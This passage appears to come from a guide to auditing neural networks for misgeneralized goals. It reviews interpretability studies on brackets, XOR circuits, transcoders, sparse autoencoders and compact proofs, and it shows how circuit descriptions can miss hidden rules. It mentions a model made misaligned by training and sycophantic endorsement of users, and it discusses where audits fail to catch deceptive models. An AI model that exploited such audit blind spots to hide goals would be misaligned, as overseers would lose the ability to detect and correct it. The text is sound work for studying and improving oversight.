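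Potochnik's defence also depends on purpose, since an assumption is useful only for understanding a particular pattern. The geneticist's assumption of an infinite population works well for studying how selection changes a large population, but it is a bad choice for deciding whether a species with 50 members left will survive, because chance may matter more than selection in so small a group. Similarly, an auditor looking for a different learned goal may want to understand a pattern that occurs on 40 inputs in 10,000, and a description that omits those inputs for clarity can't help her find it.

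A reader can still use the description as a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour if she knows which inputs the analyst used, what the description was scored against and how much disagreement the analyst accepted. If a published description gives only an average score, she should ask for the individual inputs on which the description and the network disagreed. Even perfect agreement on the original inputs does not establish how the network will behave on unfamiliar ones.

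## Circuit descriptions tested on unfamiliar inputs

An analyst can test whether a description holds on new inputs by turning it into a working network and running it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small language models that match brackets. They simplified one part of each model, as analysts often do to make networks easier to understand, and compared the simplified version with the original on several kinds of input.

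### A network that matches brackets

The models trained on 200,000 sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to match the type of the most recent bracket still open. After "([]", for example, the right choice is ")".

Each model had two layers with one attention head each. The head in the first layer appeared to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the head in the second layer then found the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues concentrated on the second head. It computes a list of 32 numbers, called a query, for the current position, and another list, called a key, for each position it can look back to. If q is the query and k_j is the key at position j, then

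attention to position j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ exp(q · k_i)

so the head draws most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They found the directions in which the queries and keys varied most, using a method called singular value decomposition, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
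- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

They fitted the reduced dimensions and the clusters to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

Some test sequences had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence but different bracket types, some had a new pattern, and some had deeper nesting than in training. The original models were always right on the familiar patterns and nearly always right on the new ones, but only about 75% accurate on the deeper sequences.

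| Version of the second head | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | Nearly always agrees with the original | Often wrong where the original is right | Misses some depths the original handles |
| One-hot attention | Agrees with the original | Agrees with the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but differed considerably on new ones. There are so many possible patterns that almost every new sequence from the training distribution has one that never occurred in training. The familiar test sequences were also unusually short, with at most 30 brackets. An analyst who checked the four-dimensional description only on those sequences would have missed its failures on ordinary inputs.

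Friedman and colleagues traced some of the failures to which features the simplification kept. Matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them. The simplified heads preserved the difference between odd and even depths fairly well but were worse at distinguishing one even depth from another, so they often chose a bracket at the wrong depth. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

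Training data that stops at depth 10 may vary little along a direction that separates depth 11 from depth 13, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation will drop it. Fitting the simplification to deeper sequences might help, but the analyst would have to know which unfamiliar inputs to include. Even in a broader sample, a feature that matters a great deal for new inputs can account for little of the variation.

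### When the description does better than the network

The one-hot version has the opposite fault of being slightly more accurate on deeper sequences than the network it was supposed to describe, though it agreed with that network on familiar and new patterns. The difference was greatest at higher depths and in cases where the original attended most to the correct bracket but still chose the wrong type.

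For example, suppose the correct opening bracket is round and gets 40% of the attention, while three square brackets get 20% each. The square brackets get 60% in total, so the network may close with a square bracket. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, which is the round bracket, and so gives the right answer.

The description "find the most recent unmatched bracket and close it" is therefore accurate only until the network starts spreading its attention too widely. The failures at depth 15 are systematic and have a cause inside the network that the simplified description omits, but nothing about them suggests a different goal. An auditor who relied on the description would expect success at that depth and might record the failures as noise.

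The four-dimensional description errs in the other direction, by predicting mistakes that the network doesn't make. This could be the more dangerous error in an audit for goal misgeneralization, because a description that underestimates a model's skills would lead the auditor to predict a capability failure instead of a misgeneralized goal.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. When they reduced one head at a time to 16 dimensions, the simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that appeared to help copy words from earlier in the function. Simplifying it lowered agreement for characters in repeated words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

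Those two figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly. When the original was wrong, the simplified versions generally agreed with it less often, even on Java. These descriptions are therefore generally less reliable for studying the model's errors than for studying its correct predictions.

Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no discernible gap from familiar inputs, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was also smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend more on nearby text.

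### Many circuits for one behaviour

If a description fails on new inputs, an analyst can look for another that fits the old ones, and there may be a great many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ways to compute it are

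- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Different methods of computing XOR always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. To explain how the network computes XOR, an analyst has to identify which steps it uses and where they take place.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested its possible circuits by removing the rest of the network and running what was left. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step, such as "A or B", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms, all with perfect scores for interchange interventions.

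As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These counts exaggerate the problem an auditor would face. XOR has only four basic cases, so it puts few constraints on a circuit, and many of the explanations differ only in which neurons perform a step. When the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it levelled off after about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also point out that one could accept several explanations if all of them predicted the network's behaviour well enough. An auditor can do this as long as the explanations make the same predictions for the inputs she is worried about. If one describes the coin agent as seeking the coin and another describes it as seeking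 the end of the level, she has to choose between them.

An obvious way to choose between circuit descriptions is to test them on inputs far from those in training. Experiments in 2026 used this approach on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The inputs were multiplied so that (0, 1) became (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1. The two best circuits remained practically tied.

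The differences between circuits were clearer in a second network, trained without random noise in its inputs, but no circuit was clearly best. One matched the network better on noisy inputs, and another did so on large inputs. Training had done little to determine how this network would behave outside the four basic cases, so its circuits could easily diverge there.

In the first network, the experimenters also changed the activity of neurons outside the circuits. Changes within the normal range had little effect on the output. Extreme changes affected it so much that none of the circuits remained a good description. A part that an analyst can safely leave out under ordinary conditions may therefore matter when activity inside the network is unusual.

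To distinguish two descriptions, the auditor needs inputs on which they predict different outputs, just as she needed levels in which two goals required different moves. Going further from the training data is not enough in itself, because the descriptions may still predict the same outputs there.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Nobody can list every circuit in larger models, so analysts use automated methods that score the connections between parts of the network and keep the important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit found this way depends on the data and on the analyst's choices. Their tasks included indirect object identification and naming a year later than a given one, and they used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

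They measured the overlap between two circuits, with sets of connections E₁ and E₂, as

J = (number of connections in both E₁ and E₂) / (number in at least one of them)

Repeating the search on 100 random resamplings of the same data gave an average overlap of 0.561 across all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. On average, the circuits' output differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs, so many were poor descriptions to begin with.

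The analyst's settings could matter even more. For the task about years, two searches of a Llama model returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. The smaller circuit's output differed from the full model's on 20% of inputs and the larger circuit's on 19%, so these error rates alone give an analyst almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

Unstable results don't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Some of the variation could come from small samples or from the approximations that make the search feasible. The overlap measure also weights every connection equally, so overlap could be low even if the important connections are stable and only the unimportant ones vary.

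The researchers tentatively suggest that analysts call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. This threshold would help detect results that depend on which examples were sampled, but not problems caused by cases missing from the data. A search on 100 resamplings of the coin agent's training levels might return the same circuit every time without showing whether it detects the coin or the end of the level.

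### A replacement that works differently

Analysts sometimes replace a layer of a network with a transcoder, a substitute that learns to produce the layer's outputs from its inputs. It learns to use only a few of its components, called features, at a time, which makes its calculations easier to follow. But a substitute can give the right outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

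|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When the training lists were varied, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to p and contributes

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

where λ and b are constants it learns. This feature lets it handle p with one active feature instead of three, and its training rewards it for using fewer. The original network does nothing special with p, so the transcoder has memorized something that the network never did.

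The difference could matter on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input x is p, p · x is 3, so the feature adds p to the output. When x is (2, 2, 0, 0, …), which lies outside the training range, p · x is 4, so the feature adds 2 to each of the first three outputs. The third output should be 0, so the transcoder would be wrong unless another feature cancelled the addition. Olah argues that such substitutes may behave differently from the original outside the training distribution, but didn't measure how often they do.

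Here the description contains a rule that the network lacks, whereas in the earlier example of the network that answers 5 on 40 sums, the description left out a rule that the network had. An auditor who trusted the transcoder might report that the network had memorized a special case and take this as evidence that it had learned something other than the intended task.

She could check by making small changes to p and running the original network. Changing the first number would change only the original's first output, but in the transcoder the memorizing feature would make the second and third outputs change too. A table of how much each output changes with each input is called a Jacobian. When Olah penalized the transcoder for having a different Jacobian from the original, the memorizing feature disappeared, though slight distortions remained in other features. He calls the work very preliminary.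 He also doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons in real models probably serve several features at once, which blurs the Jacobian.

### Conflicting accounts of the same task

Published descriptions have also conflicted. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing any two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one of the 120. Researchers trained small networks to identify that single rearrangement. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron instead checks whether the result belongs to a certain set, such as the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 3, and, if not, favours answers outside the set.

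In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication. The set-based account was compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly. Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines the two, in which the matrices rearrange a small, fixed collection of vectors.

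They then trained 100 networks and used a stricter check, which converts an account of a network into a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Although the networks' answers were essentially perfect, this minimum was 0% for every network under the account based on sets. Under the new account, it was at least 95% for 45 networks but 0% for about half.

The researchers found that many of the networks that failed the check did not fit the new account. In some, for example, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied from one neuron to another. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts described, so neither account gave any reason to expect the differences that the check revealed.

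A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against a description, because the conversion may rely on overly pessimistic assumptions. But the experiments that had supported the set-based account were also weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, the results again appeared to support it. The experiments altered activity inside the network, so even a test of mechanism can fail to expose a wrong description.

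In this task an analyst can run all 14,400 possible pairs, so she can learn what the network will answer without understanding its mechanism. When a task has too many inputs to try, two networks that give the same answers in every test might work differently and give different answers on an untested input.

### Internal signs that predict behaviour

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from many small networks trained to classify bracket sequences or form English questions. Some generalized to new inputs by a hierarchical rule, which depends on how parts of a sequence nest inside one another. Networks whose attention patterns tracked violations were more likely to follow this rule. An analyst could therefore use attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones.

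The patterns predicted the hierarchical rule even where causal tests suggested that they worked against it. A pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it, just as a barometer can predict rain. An auditor could use such patterns to decide which networks to investigate, but couldn't assume that removing a pattern would remove the behaviour.

To apply the method to the coin agent, she would need other agents whose behaviour with a moved coin she already knew. She could train them herself and look for internal patterns that separate the coin-seekers from the end-seekers. Her prediction would be less reliable if the coin agent had been trained differently from the others.

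### How far the results apply to current systems

The experiments with small networks show that a description can pass every test on familiar inputs and still fail on others. One example is enough to show this is possible, whatever the size of the network. But the experiments don't show how often it happens in the leading systems of 2026, which are much larger than any of these models. Even the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B measured only whether circuits were stable and matched the model on fairly ordinary prompts, not whether they predicted its behaviour in new situations.

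It is also unclear whether the problem gets worse with model size. The circuits from the Llama models were less stable than those from GPT-2 small, but the models differ in more than size. A large model performs many tasks with the same weights, which may limit the number of possible explanations, as it did in the small logic networks. But Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger discrepancies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge for interpretability.

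In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a description on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that might imitate it. An analyst who claims that certain units in the coin agent detect the coin should write down how those units will respond, and where the agent will go, when the coin is in the middle of the level.

She would have to repeat the test if the developer retrained the agent. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained from different random starting weights can use different mechanisms and handle unusual cases differently, so a description of one version may not hold for the next.

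## Examining what the description leaves out

The remainder is the part of a network's computation that a circuit description leaves out. If the description fails on unfamiliar inputs, the cause of a strange output may be in the remainder, and the auditor needs a way to search for it there.

### A procedure for one anomaly

Suppose an analyst has described a network as an adder, and the network answers 57 + 75 with 5. One strange answer is too little to work with, so the auditor runs similar sums and collects the ones that go wrong. She then turns the description into a working stand-in for the network, usually by keeping the parts in the circuit and replacing the activity of every other part with its average over ordinary inputs. She runs the stand-in on the failed sums and sorts them by the result:

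- **The same wrong answer.** The mechanism in the description produces the error, and she can study it there.
- **The right answer.** Something in the remainder produces the error.
- **A different wrong answer.** The description is unreliable on this input, and the analyst has to repair it first.

If the stand-in gives 132, she restores the omitted parts one at a time, giving each the activity it has in the real network on that sum, until the output changes to 5. She also starts with the complete network and replaces the suspect part's activity with its average to see whether the output is still 5.

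Both checks can miss a cause that involves more than one part, just as editing a prompt one factor at a time can miss a cause that involves several factors. She can test parts in pairs, but the published circuit for GPT-2 small leaves out 118 of the model's 144 attention heads, and those 118 heads form 6,903 pairs.

Once she has found the part, she needs to know what activates it and what it does. She records its activity on many inputs, including ones the network gets right, and measures its effect on the score of every possible answer. In this example, she finds that the part is active when the first number is 57 and the second is at least 60, and that it raises the score of 5. She then writes down predictions for sums she hasn't tried. The network should answer 5 for 57 + 60 and 57 + 98, and should answer 57 + 59 and 58 + 60 correctly.

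If the predictions succeed, the remainder contains a rule of its own. To suspect a goal, she would also need evidence that parts of the network track some outcome and change the network's moves to bring it about.

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 carried out parts of this search. Their networks are small or old by the standards of 2026.

### Carries that pass through several nines

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, examined a one-layer network with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. The network outputs the answer from left to right, so it has to determine whether to carry into a digit before it has output the digits to the right. For most digits, it uses the digit's own column and the next two to the right. It adds a carry if the next column sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to exactly 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more.

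This works for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555. In the longer sum, the units come to 10 and the tens and hundreds each come to 9, so the carry should pass through both nines and put a 1 in the thousands column. To fill that column, the network uses only the hundreds and the tens. Both come to 9, so it adds no carry. Working through the paper's pseudocode by hand gives 0 instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would do badly on such sums, and their experiments confirmed it.

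Here the description predicts the error, though an auditor would still want to check that the network's wrong answer is the 0 that the pseudocode gives. The errors occur when a carry must pass through at least two nines, and the network always leaves out a needed 1. This pattern shows that the network follows a different rule from addition, but there is no sign of a goal.

A slightly different analysis might have left part of this rule out of the description. When the researchers replaced the output of the head that adds a digit's own column with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the two heads that detect carries raised it only to 0.08. An analyst who scored the heads on those sums alone might keep only the first head, describe the network as adding columns without carrying, and dismiss the rest as noise.

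The network uses a better method for the first two digits of the answer, but Quirke and Barez did not work out what that method is. They also did not confirm by experiment how the network combines the results from the three heads.

Quirke and Barez suspected that a one-layer network lacked the capacity to handle long carries. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), they trained networks with two or three layers and added more examples of long carries to the training data. Most of these networks got more than 99.999% of problems with 5- to 15-digit numbers right. The additional layers probably made much of the difference, since the one-layer network had also trained on extra examples of long carries, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers.

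### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to do it differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers, but no single procedure for subtraction. One neuron, for example, is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, say, the first number is even. Each neuron has a small effect, but together they give the correct answer, 158, the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind.

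Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model's rules fail because they support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so the mistakes were not explained by a lack of rules for the numbers in question. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly higher for the problems the model got right.

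That conclusion rests on a slight difference between two averages. The model can also give a wrong answer because some neurons strongly support it, and the comparison measured support only for the right answer. An auditor would measure support for the wrong answer the model gave and check whether the same neurons supported it in other failures.

She would also have to look beyond the neurons in the circuit. To reduce noise, the researchers located the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly, so a part that acts only when the model goes wrong would be outside it. The circuit's high average faithfulness score of 0.96 doesn't rule out such parts. The score depends on how close the right answer comes to the highest-scoring answer, so a circuit could put a wrong answer narrowly ahead on many problems and still score well.

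The study is good evidence that the models follow rules other than the arithmetic people learn at school, and nothing in it suggests a goal. It leaves open whether the errors are noise, because with so many overlapping rules, errors could look scattered even if each had a definite cause.

### The cheese and the corner

In the maze experiments described earlier, a mouse trained with cheese near the top-right corner often went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point.

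The researchers found parts of the network that serve the intended goal. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activity that roughly corresponds to the maze, and 11 of them mark where the cheese is. To test what these 11 channels do, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In some mazes, changing one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network was enough to send the mouse to a square the researchers had chosen.

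Suppose an analyst describes the network as going to wherever these 11 channels mark the cheese. In a maze where the mouse ignores the cheese, this description wrongly predicts that the mouse will go to it, so the cause of the error lies in the part of the network that the description leaves out. Moving the cheese directed the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, which suggests that the omitted part also helps the mouse track and seek the cheese. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that everything the description leaves out works against the intended goal.

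The mouse's choices were not random. The researchers used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and they were right in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing that it would have reached the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the path.

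They had less success finding what takes the mouse to the corner. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they extended the maze's open path further into the corner. Adding this change to the network's activity made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. The experiment is therefore no evidence that this change is what normally sends the mouse to the corner.

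Of the three cases, this one comes closest to showing a goal inside a network, because the channels mark a target and the mouse's route depends on what they mark. But that target is the intended one, and the evidence that the mouse also seeks the corner comes from its behaviour. This evidence is fairly good, because each maze has only one direct route to the corner and a mouse that just pressed "up" and "right" would often get stuck. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

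### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

In large language models, a single neuron often serves several purposes, so analysts look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If x is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at some point, then

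x = Sae(x) + error

where Sae(x) is the rebuilt version and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A circuit description made of these features has the error as part of its remainder.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the error, the part of a model's activation x that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear formula applied to x predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself. If the error were formless noise, x should predict little of it. Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same words poorly as smaller ones did.

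They then separated the part of the error that the formula could predict from the part it couldn't. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, as one would expect if it consisted of features the autoencoder hadn't learned yet. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part wasn't harmless.

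Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether these errors are unusually disruptive. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that they harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In later experiments, the gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two of the model's actual activations. An auditor who compares these errors with random noise should therefore choose the noise carefully.

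None of this shows that the error contains a wrong goal. To find out whether the error causes a particular anomaly, she can replace x with Sae(x) on the anomalous inputs. If the strange output disappears, she can restore the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately to see which one brings the output back.

Later studies give reasons not to rely on how much an autoencoder reconstructs:

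- In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation while recovering almost none of the features. When some features were more common than others, all four types recovered mainly the common ones, which is bad news for anyone looking for a rare trigger.
- *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones, and that a linear formula could predict less of it. Some of the usual remainder is apparently ordinary structure that a general dictionary has no room for.
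- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders for the same place in a small Gemma model. The amount each failed to reconstruct had almost no correlation with mistakes about how its features jointly affect the output.

The published percentages are also hard to compare. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, some measure how much activity the autoencoder failed to rebuild, while others measure how much of a circuit's influence passes through the error.

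### Tracing misaligned answers to features

In December 2025 OpenAI published a quicker way to search for the cause of a bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with prompts that sometimes get a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one. Testing each feature separately would take too long, because their dictionaries typically have 2 million features. They therefore estimate each feature's effect on an answer with

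δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activity at some point in the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how small changes in a would affect the loss on the answer, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that answer. So δ estimates how much the loss would rise if activity along d returned to its average.

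Suppose activity along d is 3 above average, and g · d is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. Then δ is 0.6 for the bad answer, which the feature makes more likely, and −0.3 for the acceptable answer, which it makes less likely. The difference of 0.9 measures how strongly the feature promotes the bad answer over the acceptable one. The researchers average such differences over many pairs of answers and keep the 100 features with the highest values. They test each one directly by strengthening or weakening it while the model writes, and have GPT-5 grade the results.

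They tried the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, and the same feature ranked first in both cases. This feature is most active on heated political argument, and strengthening it makes a model's writing provocative and extreme. In separate models without these problems, strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

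The same feature causes both kinds of bad answer, so it is unlikely to be noise. But it seems to encode a writing style, and the experiments don't show that it tracks any outcome the model is trying to bring about.

The method ranks only features in the autoencoder's dictionary, so it won't identify a cause that the autoencoder failed to learn. An auditor could calculate the same estimate for the total reconstruction error and compare it with those for the top features. The method also treats average activity as neutral, so a feature that is equally active on every prompt gets a δ of zero, even if it always pushes the model towards bad answers. Finally, the formula assumes that the gradient stays constant, so its estimates can be far off for large changes.

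### Zero, average or worst case

The auditor still has to make some assumption about the effect of whatever she can't explain. Suppose a described circuit puts the right answer ahead by 0.8, and ten omitted parts each raise or lower this lead by 0.1.

| Treatment | Assumption about the ten parts | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | They have no effect | 0.8 |
| Average noise | They act independently, so their effects mostly cancel | 0.8, typically give or take 0.3 |
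| Worst case | They all lower the lead | −0.2 |

If the parts act independently and are equally likely to raise or lower the lead, all ten will lower it on about one input in 1,024. But if the same trigger makes all ten lower it, the network will go wrong every time the trigger appears. The audit is meant to find out whether the remainder contains a hidden rule, and treating the remainder as average noise assumes that it doesn't.

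The worst-case treatment avoids that assumption. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to prove guarantees about the accuracy of 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying the number with the most attention. Each proof consists of a calculation on a network's weights and an argument that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't cover a part of the network, the calculation assumes that the part lowers accuracy as much as possible.

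The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Proving this by running every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network. A proof that used some knowledge of the mechanism needed only about 2²⁵ operations, around four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

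The guarantees get weaker because worst cases add up. A proof may assume the most harmful input for one part and a different input for another, although the network can never receive both at once. A technique that partly corrects for this raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors in successive steps could, in theory, combine into an error far larger than the real one. They call this compounding of structureless errors a key challenge for the method. By contrast, treating a minor part as zero appeared harmless. When they deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

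Even a strong guarantee of accuracy may not settle an auditor's question, because it doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow a rule. Gross and colleagues' framework allows other ways of scoring outputs, so an auditor who suspected a particular proxy could try to prove a limit on how often the network's outputs satisfy it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee. The proofs described earlier, about networks that combine rearrangements, used the method in this way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves, in tests on vision models, that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Because such a proof concerns agreement with the network, it covers errors as well as correct answers, but only within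 that region.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has been developing the average-case treatment. Its goal, described in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, is to learn about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for some simple networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that good estimates of this kind for leading models should make it possible to catch deceptive models during training.

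That is still a long way off. The 2026 paper lists trained networks as an open problem and says that solving it will probably require a record of how training changed the weights. ARC doesn't fully understand some of the trained networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, even though each has fewer than 1,500 weights. This matters for audits because training puts rules into a network, and a rule the analyst missed can make the parts left out of the description act together.

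### When to call the remainder noise

An auditor can reasonably call a remainder noise if it meets three conditions:

- **No common trigger.** The inputs on which it changes the output share no feature that other inputs lack.
- **No common direction.** It doesn't repeatedly favour the same answer or outcome.
- **No predictive effect.** Knowing how it behaved on some inputs doesn't help to predict errors on new ones.

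A remainder can be small and still fail these conditions, but failing one of them doesn't show that the model learned a different goal. If part of the remainder disturbs the answer in a different way each time the input is long, it has a trigger but no consistent direction, and probably reflects a missing skill. A part that slightly favours the answer 5 on every input has a direction but no trigger, and will cause errors only when the right answer is barely ahead of 5.

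The predictive test is the most reliable, because it can reveal a pattern that the auditor hasn't managed to put into words. She can divide the inputs in half, look for patterns in one half, and use them to predict errors in the other. With the network that answers 5 on 40 sums, she might notice that every error in the first half starts with 57. In the other half, the network will also get about 40% of the sums that start with 57 wrong, compared with 0.4% of all sums. If the 40 errors were scattered at random, no pattern from one half would predict errors in the other better than chance.

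Using fresh inputs also protects her from finding patterns that aren't there. If she checks 100 irrelevant features and accepts any link that would arise by chance one time in 20, she should expect about five false triggers. If she finds no pattern, that is evidence only against the features she tried.

She has to apply all three tests to off-distribution inputs as well, because the parts of the coin agent that steer it to the right-hand end would cause no errors on its training levels.

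## Combining the evidence and reporting a verdict

Suppose the auditor has tested a coin agent and found that its errors are consistent, and that when it misses the coin it usually reaches the end of the level. This behaviour suggests a different goal, but an analyst then gives her a circuit description that shows no goal except the coin. The more often such descriptions miss a goal that is present, the less this one should reassure her.

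### How much a clean description is worth

She can combine the evidence using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation treats the factors as independent.

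Before any tests, she gives odds of 1 to 19 that the agent learned a different goal, which is a probability of 5%. Consistent errors are three times as likely from an agent with a different goal as from one without, and errors that follow a proxy goal are 16 times as likely. The odds become

(1/19) × 3 × 16 = 48/19

which is a probability of about 72%. Now suppose that circuit descriptions miss half of the goals that are present, and raise no alarm in 95% of clean models (those without a different goal). A description that raises no alarm then changes the odds to

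(48/19) × (0.50/0.95) ≈ 1.33

so the probability is still about 57%. If she assumes that descriptions miss only 5% of the goals present, the last factor is 0.05/0.95 and the probability falls to about 12%. If they miss 95%, the factor is 1 and the description tells her nothing.

An alarm would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. With a miss rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm would multiply the odds by 0.50/0.05, or 10, and raise the probability from 72% to 96%.

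Treating the factors as independent is risky because errors that follow a proxy goal are usually consistent as well, so the factor of 3 may count the same fact twice. Without it, the final probability is 31% instead of 57%. The starting odds are also a guess, and odds of 1 to 99 would give 20%. The auditor should therefore report each factor so readers can replace the ones they doubt.

### How often audits miss a hidden behaviour

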